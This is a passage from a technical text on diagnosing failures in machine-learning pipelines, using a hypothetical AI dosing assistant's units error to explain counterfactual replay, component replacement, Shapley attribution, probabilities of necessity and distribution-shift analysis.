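Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a method for such questions in medicine, where a doctor might ask whether a patient would have survived under another treatment. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models. The sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum:

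chosen token = the t that maximizes log p(t) + g(t)

Here p(t) is the token's probability and g(t) is its noise, which the sampler draws from a Gumbel distribution. This distribution ensures that the sampler picks each token with probability p(t). A same-noise replay changes the prompt, and therefore the probabilities, but keeps every g(t).

Suppose the dosing model can give only two answers. When the prompt contains the pounds value, 154, the model answers 231 mg with probability 0.90. In the other runs it uses the patient's height or another clue to work out the right dose, 105 mg. With the corrected weight of 70 kg, the probability of 231 mg is 0.02. The table shows two possible failed runs with invented noise:

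| | Noise | Sum with pounds value | Sum with corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: 231 mg | 0.4 | **0.29** | −3.51 |
| Run A: 105 mg | 1.1 | −1.20 | **1.08** |
| Run B: 231 mg | 4.0 | **3.89** | **0.09** |
| Run B: 105 mg | −0.3 | −2.60 | −0.32 |

The larger sum, in bold, determines the answer. Correcting the weight would have prevented the failure in run A but not in run B, where the noise strongly favoured 231 mg.

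If nobody recorded the noise, an investigator can still calculate how often a failure would persist. With the corrected value, the model answers 231 mg only when that answer's noise exceeds the other's by more than 3.89, which happens in 2% of runs. All of these runs are among the 90% that fail with the pounds value, so the share of those failures that would persist is 0.02/0.90 = 0.022.

This is slightly higher than the 0.020 for a new run, because the failure is evidence that the noise favoured 231 mg. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) observes that the method always raises the probability of the token the model originally chose.

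### What has to line up

When an answer has many tokens, the sampler uses new noise at each position. To save storage, Chatzi and colleagues record the random number generator's state at each step and recreate the noise from it. Reusing only the original seed isn't enough when the changed text has a different number of tokens, because the random numbers no longer match the same steps.

In their tests on 2,000 questions, text generated with the old noise stayed closer to the original than text generated with new noise. The resemblance can still fade. When they changed a captain's name from Lyra to Maeve in a short story, the next sentence stayed the same, but the endings differed. If the dosing model adds a sentence about units, the noise that influenced the dose may apply to a different word instead. Shah leaves shared noise out of his tool because it is hard to keep across conversations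 that have diverged.

Serving software has begun to provide the necessary seeds. LMSYS added per-request seeds to SGLang's deterministic mode, and the sampler computes its Gumbel noise from them. However, Xin and colleagues found that in their version of SGLang, seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used a different sampling method.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) also uses the same noise to sample outputs from two different models, to compare them with less random variation.

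### Why the answer depends on the noise model

The Gumbel-max method is one of several ways to produce the probabilities 0.90 and 0.02. Another sampler could place the answers side by side on a line from 0 to 1, with the more probable answer first, and pick a random point. The answer 231 mg covers 0 to 0.90 when the input is the pounds value, and 105 mg covers 0 to 0.98 when the input is corrected. Any point that gave 231 mg before now gives 105 mg, so the failure never persists.

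A third noise model could use separate, unrelated noise for each prompt. The difference between the three is small when the correction nearly eliminates the failure, but it grows if the correction only lowers the probability to 0.45:

| Noise model | Failure persists if the corrected probability is 0.02 | If it is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.022 | 0.50 |
| Separate noise for each prompt | 0.020 | 0.45 |
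| Points on a line, more probable answer first | 0 | 0.39 |

All three models match the observed failure rates, so no number of reruns can show which one is right. Oberst and Sontag make the same point with an example of four outcomes, where just reordering the outcomes changes the conclusion about what would have happened.

They defend Gumbel-max with a condition called counterfactual stability. A change of input should not switch the result from one outcome to another unless the second has become relatively more likely. For example, if a sampler chose A when A was favoured 60 to 40, it should still choose A at 70 to 30. With only two possible answers, any noise model that meets this condition gives 0.022, the highest value the two probabilities allow.

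With more answers, Gumbel-max can give odd results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a case where the observed outcome gives no information about which of two other outcomes was more likely, yet the method raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other. Chatzi and colleagues also acknowledge that whether stability is a sensible requirement depends on the application.

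If the hospital's server used Gumbel noise and recorded it, a replay shows what that server would have done. But another server could run the same model with a different sampler, produce the same failure rates and lead to a different verdict on this patient's dose. The verdict depends partly on a programming choice unrelated to the weight or the model, so an investigator who reports it should name the sampler or the assumed noise model.

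## Replacing one component at a time

The most direct way to test a suspected component is to replace it with a trusted one and repeat the request with everything else unchanged. If the failure disappears, it depended on the replaced component. Cloudflare's engineers did this when they loaded an older feature file, and Anthropic's did something similar when they removed single lines from Claude Code's prompt.

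For the dosing assistant, three replacements are enough to tell the three routes to 231 mg apart. The right dose is 105 mg:

| Replacement | Dose on the data route | Integration route | Model route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed's row, as its specification requires | **105 mg** | 231 mg | 231 mg |
| Join that converts pounds to kilograms | 231 mg | **105 mg** | 231 mg |
| Pharmacist who calculates from the prompt alone | 231 mg | 231 mg | **105 mg** |

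If the model's output varies, the investigator has to run each combination many times and compare failure rates instead of single doses.

The test works only if the replacement is well chosen. On the integration route, the feed correctly delivers "154, lb". If the investigator replaces that row with "70, kg", the dose becomes 105 mg, which wrongly makes the feed appear to be at fault. Similarly, if the investigator replaces the model with a pharmacist who can see that the patient can't weigh 154 kg, the pharmacist will give the right dose on all three routes, and the model will appear to be at fault each time.

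### What each replacement assumes

| Replacement | Assumption | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A person's answer | The person is right and sees only what the component saw | The person may correct a mistake made upstream |
| An earlier version | It handled such requests correctly and still fits the other parts | Other parts may have changed to suit the newer version |
| A known-good file | Its contents are still right for this request | It may lack a recent change, such as a new dosing rule |
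| A different model | It differs only in making fewer mistakes | It may compensate for bad data that the old model accepted |
| Nothing (the part is removed) | The pipeline can work without the part | Removing it may cause a different failure |
| The output the specification requires | The specification is right | A wrong specification can clear a faulty part |

Even when a sound replacement fixes a failure, the replaced component may only have passed on a wrong value from elsewhere. Cloudflare restored service with an older file, but the fault was in the query that had written the new file.

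### Human repairs to an image-captioning system

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, used people as the trusted replacements. They studied a system that wrote captions for photographs, built before a single model could do this well. It had three learned components:

- A visual detector listed words for what was in the image, with a score for each.
- A language model turned the words into 500 possible captions, without access to the image.
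- A reranker compared the captions with the image and picked one.

Crowd workers corrected each component's output. They added and removed words on the detector's list. They struck out captions from the language model that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and like the model, they did not see the image. They did see the image when they chose up to three of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers put each correction back into the system, let the later components run as usual, and had workers rate the final captions for 1,000 images.

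| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 | 50% |

The reranker comes last, so no later component can spoil a correction to it, but the designers had expected improving the detector to help more. The reranker can only reorder the ten captions it receives, and for 19.2% of the images, most workers found none of them good.

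These gains are what a nearly perfect component would achieve, and engineers may be unable to build one. Nushi and colleagues suggest applying only some of the human corrections to simulate a realistic repair. The full set of corrections and ratings cost $1,850. The method also works only if people can read what passes between the components, as they can with the dosing assistant's rows and prompts.

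### Corrections that make the result worse

One caption described a blender on top of a cake, although the photograph showed no blender. The detector listed "blender" with a score of 0.57, the language model built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker picked that sentence despite the low score. Correcting any one of the three could have prevented the caption, so preventing it by replacing one component would not prove that the other two had worked properly.

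Correcting one component's output can also make the final result worse. Another photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, with a keyboard. The detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of one. After the researchers corrected the list, the new caption was worse. It described a person wearing the glasses and holding the bear, because the language model had treated a bear in glasses as unlikely.

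Correcting only the detector's activity words, such as "holding", lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a drop of seven images in 1,000 that could be chance. Correcting only the objects raised the share to 69.1%, slightly better than correcting both.

Such effects are likely when components have adapted to each other's mistakes. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the reranker could learn to reject captions that mention a person, because the earlier components often get those wrong. It would keep rejecting them after someone repaired those components.

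Ordinary code can have the same problem. Suppose the hospital's feed delivers 154 when it should deliver 70, and a programmer has quietly made the template divide every weight by 2.2. The two faults cancel, and the patient gets 105 mg. If the hospital then repairs the feed, the template turns 70 kg into 31.8 kg and the dose falls to 47.7 mg. Replacing a faulty part with a correct one has caused a failure, and an investigator who looks only at the latest change will blame the repair.

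Retraining the later components does not always help. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied a system that estimates distances from a pair of camera images and uses those distances to detect cars and pedestrians. They trained the distance model differently, which lowered its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors. With one type of detector, the accuracy score fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians.

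The new distance model was better at close range but worse far away, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, so the new model should have improved those results. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians had hampered the detector's training. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model raised its pedestrian score from 30.5 to 34.2.

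### Dividing the credit between two repairs

Suppose the feed sends pounds as kilograms, and 90% of a batch of replayed dosing requests fail. The hospital can correct the data, or it can make the model check for implausible weights before it calculates. A simple upper limit would miss 154 kg, so the check compares each weight with the patient's height and earlier weights. Testing every combination gives these failure rates:

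| | No check | Model checks weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data uncorrected | 90% | 10% |
| Data corrected | 2% | 1% |

The credit each repair gets depends on the order of the repairs. Correcting the data lowers the failure rate by 88 percentage points if it is done first, but by only 9 if the check is already in place. Adding the check lowers the rate by 80 points if it is done first and by 1 if it is done second. Testing each repair alone therefore credits the two with a total of 168 points, although together they lower the rate by only 89.

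Shapley values, which average over the possible orders, avoid this double counting. The data correction gets (88 + 9)/2 = 48.5 points and the check gets (80 + 1)/2 = 40.5, which add up to 89. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, give the general formula for n components:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of replacements that does not include component i. |S| is the number of replacements in S, and v(S) is the pipeline's success rate with those replacements. With two components, each bracketed weight is ½.

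Yang and colleagues used the formula on AI agents with four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They started with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in every module and then substituted a test model in all 16 combinations of modules. They chose a default model of moderate ability so that improvements would show. A module's score therefore measures the test model's advantage over Llama 3 8B in that module, and a stronger default would leave less to gain.

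The results also depend on which replacement the investigator chooses. If the hospital tried a better check that left 3% of requests failing instead of 10%, and the failure rate with corrected data as well was still 1%, the shares would become 45 points for the data and 44 for the check. The model's share would rise, although the model that produced the wrong doses had not changed.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) looked for interactions by testing all 32 combinations of five additions to an AI agent: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. In a question-answering test with Llama 3.1 8B, planning had a negative Shapley value, meaning it made the agent worse on average. Adding structured reasoning to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.217. In an agent that also had planning and reflection, the same addition raised the score from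 0.160 to 0.254, a gain that testing one addition at a time would have missed.

That reversal may be due to chance, because each of the four scores comes from a single round of 100 questions. Over ten rounds, the combination that had scored 0.254 averaged 0.170. Interactions may also matter less in better models. With Claude Haiku 4.5, an agent with all five additions scored 0.398 and one with only tools scored 0.396.

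### Why averages don't identify the fault

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, restate the classic argument that only Shapley values meet all three of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, parts that contribute equally get equal shares, and a part's share depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they rise. They also show that a part can receive more blame after its performance improves.

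For example, suppose the hospital switches to a feed that mixes up patients instead of units. Without the check, 85% of requests fail instead of 90%. With the check, 40% would fail instead of 10%, because another patient's weight often looks plausible. With corrected data, the rates are still 2% without the check and 1% with it. The feed's share rises from 48.5 points to (83 + 39)/2 = 61, even though fewer patients get a wrong dose.

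The hospital can choose a repair from the original four failure rates, without an average. It should correct the data first, which lowers the failure rate to 2%, and then decide whether the check is worth a further reduction of one percentage point.

The hospital needs the specifications to find out which part is at fault. If the model's specification only requires it to calculate from the weight in the prompt, then 154 × 1.5 = 231 is correct, the feed is at fault, and the 40.5 points measure the value of a safeguard that nobody had specified. If the specification also requires a check for implausible weights, the model is at fault too. The failure rates are the same in both cases, so they alone can't show which one applies.

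Wang, Ayoub and colleagues (2013), in *Contract-based Blame Assignment by Trace Analysis*, therefore begin with the specifications, which they call contracts. They list the parts that broke their contracts in a recorded run, then work out by analysis whether the failure would have been avoided if some of those parts had behaved correctly.

Their example is an operation with a laser scalpel and a ventilator, which must never be on together because the laser could start a fire in concentrated oxygen. A coordinator program compares the patient's blood oxygen with a threshold and sends instructions to each device's controller. In the recorded run, the oxygen level was 98 and the threshold was 95, so the coordinator should have turned the laser on and the ventilator off. It sent the opposite instructions, but the laser's controller turned the laser on anyway, so both devices were on.

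The coordinator and the laser's controller had both broken their contracts. Correcting the laser's controller would have kept the laser off, and correcting the coordinator would have kept the ventilator off. Either correction alone would have prevented the danger, so the method assigns blame to each component separately rather than dividing it between them. It excludes the ventilator's controller, which followed its instruction.

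The method can't rerun the system, so it needs rules for how the other parts would have responded:

- A working part repeats its recorded output if its input stays the same.
- If its input changes, it may give any output that its contract allows.
- A faulty part that the investigator has not replaced repeats its recorded output, even if its input changes.

The last rule is a poor assumption for a language model, because its answer will probably change with the prompt. An earlier method by Gössler and colleagues also kept the recorded behaviour of working parts fixed. In the dosing assistant, that method would correct the feed to 70 kg but keep the model's recorded answer of 231 mg, so the correction would seem to have no effect. Wang and colleagues object to this, as does *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015). The 2015 paper adds that later versions of Gössler's method recalculate the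 parts of the log that the replacement affects. *A general framework for blaming in component-based systems* uses the same kind of what-if question to separate faults that contributed to a failure from those that had little or no effect, partly to determine suppliers' liability.

The method's accuracy depends on the contracts. If the coordinator's contract had mistakenly allowed the instructions the coordinator sent, the method would have attributed the failure only to the laser's controller. Learned components are even harder to assess. No contract specifies what score the captioning system's detector should have given "blender", and the dosing model's contract specifies only an error rate.

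### Testing without a known right answer

Replacement also requires someone to judge whether the new output is right. When nobody can, a tester can check whether outputs are consistent with each other by using a metamorphic relation, which is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, doubling a patient's weight should double the dose if the drug has no maximum dose, and changing the patient's name should have no effect.

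Such relations can miss a consistent mistake. If the model always converts kilograms to pounds first, it answers 231 mg for 70 kg and 462 mg for 140 kg. The dose doubles as it should, but both answers are wrong.

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, use metamorphic relations to compare the components of a pipeline. Their method runs each test input twice, once unchanged and once with an alteration such as simulated fog, and records every component's output. A test counts as a system failure if any component breaks one of its relations. A component's failure contribution is:

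FC = failed tests in which the component broke a relation / all failed tests

Each component's share is its FC divided by the sum of all components' FCs. The full procedure also counts a component's running in only one of the two runs as a deviation.

They tried this on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. An object detector looks for signs, signals and other objects, and passes some of them to one of five classifiers, such as one that reads speed limits. The detector's relations required that it find no new objects after the image was altered, and that the objects it still detected keep their labels and nearly the same positions. Each classifier had to give the same label as before.

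Only two of the five classifiers ran during the test. The detector had the highest score under all ten types of alteration in the published results. With fog, it scored 0.45, against 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. Under the formula, the scores for each type of alteration should add up to 1, but the fog scores add up to 0.85 and the scores for altered brightness add up to 1.05. The scores are therefore safer to read as a ranking than as shares of the failures.

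Chowdhury and D'Souza also used the method to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers whose true accuracy they knew. The estimates were 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points too high. The classifier with the lowest estimate, 81.33%, had a true accuracy of 80.00%, but another classifier was slightly worse, with a true accuracy of 79.84%. The classifiers worked side by side, so the test could not show whether the method finds the origin of an error that passes from one component to the next.

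In a chain, the wrong component can easily get the highest score. Suppose 100 tests of the dosing assistant fail after small changes to the input format. In 80 of them, the join misreads the weight, so the model's dose changes too. In the other 20, the join works and the model makes the mistake. The join's FC is 80/100 = 0.8 and the model's is 100/100 = 1. Their shares are 44% and 56%, so the model ranks first although 80% of the failures began in the join.

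Blaming the first component that breaks a relation would give the right answer here, but Chowdhury and D'Souza warn that an earlier component may have made a mistake that its relations don't cover. They call their attribution correlational and suggest adding interventions in future work. For the dosing assistant, the investigator could repeat the 100 tests with the join's correct output inserted before the template. If 80 of the failures disappeared, that would be good evidence that those 80 had started at or before the join.

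## Judging causes from failure rates

Replays measure how often a pipeline fails across many runs, but an investigator usually wants to know what caused one failure. Suppose 90% of replays fail when the dosing assistant's prompt gives the wrong weight, 154 kg, and 2% fail when it gives the correct weight, 70 kg. These rates suggest, but don't prove, that the wrong weight caused this patient's order for 231 mg.

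### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity (PN). This is the probability that a failure would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both did occur. Failure rates usually can't determine PN exactly, but they limit it. If p1 is the failure rate with the suspected cause and p0 is the rate without it, then:

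max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs with the wrong weight fail, and only 20 would fail with the correct weight and the same random numbers. At one extreme, all 20 are among the original 900 failures, so the wrong weight was necessary for the other 880, a share of 880/900 = 0.978. At the other extreme, all 20 are among the 100 runs that originally succeeded, so the wrong weight was necessary for all 900 failures.

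| Failure rate with the cause | Without it | Range for PN |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.978 to 1 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.50 to 0.61 |
| 10% | 6% | 0.40 to 1 |

In the first row, the investigator can attribute the failure to the wrong weight with confidence. The limits in the second row match the two extremes in the earlier comparison of noise models. In the third row, the cause may have been necessary for anywhere from fewer than half of the failures to all of them. More replays would measure the two rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. A same-noise replay could resolve this uncertainty if the server had recorded its random numbers.

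Courts have often accepted a cause if it at least doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl point out that this rule is cautious, because a doubled risk means PN is at least 0.5. In the third row, the risk rises by a factor of only 1.67, so the cause would fail the test even if it was necessary every time.

### What the limits assume

If a cause can produce failures but never prevent them, PN equals the lower limit, which would be 0.40 in the third row. This assumption, called monotonicity, is risky for language models. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models right or wrong answers to the intermediate steps of tasks with images and video. On "cognitive" tasks, 10 of the 12 models got better final results with wrong intermediate answers than with none. Similarly, an implausible weight might prompt a dosing model to check its units and avoid another mistake.

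The limits also assume that the presence of the cause did not depend on anything else that affects the failure rate. A replay meets this condition because the investigator sets the weight, but production logs may not. For example, if outside clinics send the wrong weights and also treat the most complicated patients, their requests would fail more often even with correct weights.

Tian and Pearl show how misleading an experiment can be for one particular case, using invented figures for a drug:

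| Deaths per 1,000 | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned the drug at random | 16 | 14 |
| Patients chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

The experiment alone suggests a PN of at least (16 − 14)/16 = 0.125 for a patient who took the drug and died. It also shows that 14 per 1,000 patients would die if nobody took the drug. Among patients who chose for themselves, half avoided the drug, and 28 per 1,000 of those died, which is 14 per 1,000 of the whole group. These patients account for all the deaths that would occur without the drug, so everyone who chose the drug would have survived without it, and PN is 1.

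The hospital could make the same mistake by replaying a random sample of all its requests. The failed request may belong to a group that a wrong weight affects differently, so it is better to replay that request itself.

### Causes that are necessary but rarely sufficient

A cause can be necessary for a failure without usually producing one. Suppose a bug raises the rate of wrong doses from 0.1% to 2%. The probability of necessity is then at least 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95, so the bug was very probably necessary for any particular wrong dose. But the probability of sufficiency, the chance that adding the bug would turn a success into a failure, is only about 2%. An engineer who puts the bug back and runs the request ten times will probably see ten correct doses, and may wrongly rule out the bug.

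*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reproducing a failure, which requires sufficient conditions, from avoiding it, which requires changing something necessary. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) notes that a cause may explain a rare event well even though its probability of sufficiency is small.

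Hu and colleagues use lower limits on both probabilities to find which intermediate step matters most. In one task, supplying the right answer to one step raised final accuracy from 27% to 65%, which eliminated (65 − 27)/(100 − 27) = 52% of the failures. The model was worse at another step, but that step mattered less, so an investigator who blames the least accurate component could be blaming the wrong one.

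Like the responsibility scores for database rows, PN measures dependence, so it can be high for a part that works correctly. The limits above also treat each dose as either right or wrong. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends them to graded outcomes, which would let a hospital distinguish a slightly high dose from a dangerous one.

### How many replays are enough

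The failure rates are themselves estimates. To tell two rates apart, an investigator needs about this many runs of each version:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)] / (p1 − p0)²

The factor 7.85 gives a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 2% and 4%, n is 7.85 × 0.058/0.0004, or about 1,140. The formula is unreliable for very small numbers of runs, so the first figure below comes from an exact calculation:

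| Rates to tell apart | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 2% and 90% | 5 |
| 6% and 10% | About 720 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |

A large effect takes few calls to the model to confirm, while a small one can require thousands. After 100 runs without a failure, rates of up to about 3% remain plausible, because a system that fails 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ruling out a rate above 0.1% by the same standard takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

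An estimate of PN should have its own margin of error. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard approximation, the delta method, to calculate how many samples are needed to estimate PN's limits. If one version fails in 90 of 100 runs and the other in 2 of 100, this approximation puts the lower limit for PN between 0.91 and 0.99. If they fail in 10 and 6 runs instead, the lower limit could be anywhere from 0 to 0.77, so we can learn almost nothing about the cause from 100 runs of each version.

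Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software tasks. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and scores still varied at temperature 0. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. Each run can be long and expensive. If a developer ran the benchmark only once before an update and once after, a drop of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

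### When a wrong answer is evidence of a model fault

Even a model that meets the hospital's limit of one wrong dose in 1,000 can make ten mistakes in a day of 10,000 requests. To test for a model fault, the hospital can check the answers to a fixed number of correct prompts and calculate how often a model at the limit would do at least as badly. For 1,000 prompts, the results are:

| Wrong doses in 1,000 | Chance of at least this many at the permitted rate |
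|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 2% |

If the permitted rate is one wrong dose per 1,000 prompts, one wrong dose in 1,000 prompts is no evidence of a model fault, but four are fairly strong evidence. A single wrong dose would count as evidence only in a much smaller sample. In 50 prompts, for example, the chance of at least one wrong dose at the permitted rate is 4.9%, just below the usual 5% threshold.

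The hospital has to choose the sample before looking at the results. The wrong dose that prompted the investigation is a reason to run the test, but the hospital should leave it out of the count, because starting with a known error makes even a good model look bad. Complaints are also a poor basis for the count because people may not notice some of the wrong doses.

The test can easily miss a real fault. With 1,000 prompts, the threshold is four mistakes, and a model that errs three times as often as permitted would reach it only about 35% of the time. With 3,000 prompts, the threshold is seven mistakes, and the same model would reach it 79% of the time.

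Replaying a failed prompt shows whether the failure is repeatable, but not whether the model's error rate is above the specified limit. Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any prompt, while another always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have the same overall error rate and meet the specification. Twenty replays of a failed prompt would almost certainly distinguish them, since the second model would fail every time. Its mistake is worth fixing even though its overall error rate is within the limit. Finding out whether the mistake affects a whole type of request requires testing other prompts of that type against that type's limit.

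In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj (2026) recommends that such tests return one of three verdicts: pass, fail or inconclusive. The inconclusive verdict keeps developers from treating a non-significant result from a small sample as proof that the model is fine. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 a run, checking 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

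Sequential testing reduces the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. To compare the permitted error rate of 0.1% with a rate of 0.3%, the hospital starts with a score of 1. Each wrong dose multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct dose multiplies it by 99.7/99.9, or about 0.998. The hospital concludes that the model is at fault if the score reaches 16 or more, and that the model is acceptable if it falls to 0.21 or less. These thresholds keep the risk of a false alarm to about 5% and the risk of missing the higher rate to about 20%.

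The model would fail if three of the first 260 doses were wrong and pass if 778 doses in a row were correct. In Bhardwaj's experiments, sequential testing needed 78% fewer runs than a fixed sample. Sequential testing also lets the hospital check the score after every dose, whereas repeating an ordinary 5% test every day would eventually produce a false alarm even if nothing had changed.

### Splitting a fall in accuracy

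Sometimes no single answer stands out, but accuracy falls across many requests. Suppose the dosing assistant gets 97% of easy cases and 77% of hard cases right. Hard cases rise from 10% to 30% of all requests, and overall accuracy falls from 95% to 89%:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% of requests, 97% right | 10% of requests, 77% right | 95% |
| New mix, old accuracy | 70% of requests, 97% right | 30% of requests, 77% right | 91% |
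| After | 70% of requests, 95% right | 30% of requests, 75% right | 89% |

The middle row, which is hypothetical, shows that the changed mix accounts for four points of the six-point fall, and worse performance within the two groups accounts for the other two. If the hospital looked for a bug to explain the whole fall, it probably wouldn't find one, because fixing the worse performance would still leave four points.

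The split can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose accuracy on easy cases had stayed at 97% and accuracy on hard cases had fallen to 70.3%, which also gives 89% overall. Changing the mix first still attributes four points to the mix and two to performance. Changing performance first attributes 5.3 points to the mix and only 0.7 to performance, because hard cases were rare in the old mix.

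*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) addresses this by comparing performance on a shared mix, which gives the most weight to cases that are common in both periods. If a type of case has share p before and q after, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q). In the dosing example, the shared mix is 84% easy and 16% hard. When only hard cases get worse, the method attributes 1.1 points to performance, which is between the two earlier answers.

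Real requests have many features and no obvious groups, so the method trains a classifier to guess whether each case comes from the old or the new data. Cases that the classifier can't place confidently get the most weight. The method then splits the fall into three parts:

- a shift toward cases that were already present but harder
- a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, measured on the shared mix
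- poor performance on cases that were rare or absent before

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a model that used census data to predict whether people had jobs. The model was trained on data from West Virginia, where its accuracy was 70%, but its accuracy in Maryland was 61%. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. This was correct, because they had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. A new model that included education, still trained only on West Virginia data, reached 70% in Maryland.

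### What these methods need

Cai and colleagues' method needs true outcomes from both periods and enough similar cases to compare. If the hospital had never treated infants before, it would have no earlier results for judging whether its model had got worse at dosing them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in the input-outcome relation is not well defined when the inputs don't overlap, and proposes another.

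The comparison gets harder as the number of features grows. In tests reported in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026), comparing each case with its nearest neighbours stopped working at 64 features. The paper's own classifier-based method worked with up to 128 or 256, depending on the type of classifier. Numerical representations of text often have more than that.

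Other methods look for the variables responsible. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a fall in performance among the processes that generate the data, but this requires knowing which variables affect which. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies this idea to brain scans, separating changes in the scanners from differences in how radiologists mark the images. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) uses Shapley values to divide the effect among variables. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) identified the features behind a shift up to 60% more accurately than earlier methods, in tests where the researchers had created the shifts from known features.

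An average can also hide a large fall in performance for one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether performance has fallen by more than a chosen amount in any sufficiently large group. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, their test detected harmful changes in the inputs 94% of the time, but harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes only 56% of the time. A negative result from a hospital with less data would be weak evidence that nothing had changed.

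### A units error that looks like drift

All these methods use recorded values, so a pipeline fault can look like a change in the patients. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, 500 weigh 70 kg (154 pounds) and 10 weigh 154 kg. If a fifth of the weights in each group arrive in pounds without their unit, the records will show 108 patients at 154 kg, of whom 100 actually weigh 70 kg.

The patients' true weights and the dosing rule have not changed. But the average recorded weight rises by 24%, which looks like covariate shift toward heavier patients. The right dose for a recorded weight of 154 kg used to be 231 mg and is now 105 mg for 93% of patients with that recorded weight, which looks like concept shift.

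If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model may learn to give 105 mg at 154 kg. That would be less than half the right dose for a patient who really weighs 154 kg, and the problem would remain after someone repaired the feed.

Singh and colleagues found a real case of this kind. A model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital lost 6.1% in accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients. The number of emergency visits stood out in the tests for both kinds of shift, which suggested that the hospitals' definitions of it differed, not just their patients. The researchers confirmed that the hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected it, the change in inputs no longer caused a significant fall in accuracy in any group, although the relation between inputs and outcomes could still have changed.

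Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how much the wrong assumption matters. They used a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. In one scenario, customers really listened less. In another, a failed join replaced the listening figures of half the customers with zeros. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, without using the new outcomes:

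| What changed | Error if nothing had changed | Error if the customers had changed | Error if only the records had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The column headings give the assumption behind each estimate. Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but using a method whose assumption was wrong gave worse results than ignoring the change.

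Their own method simulates both changes on old data with known outcomes. For the dosing assistant, the hospital would take last month's checked requests, convert a fifth of the weights to pounds, adjust the mix of patients to match this month's, and run the model. It would then repeat the test without the conversion to estimate how much fixing the units would help.

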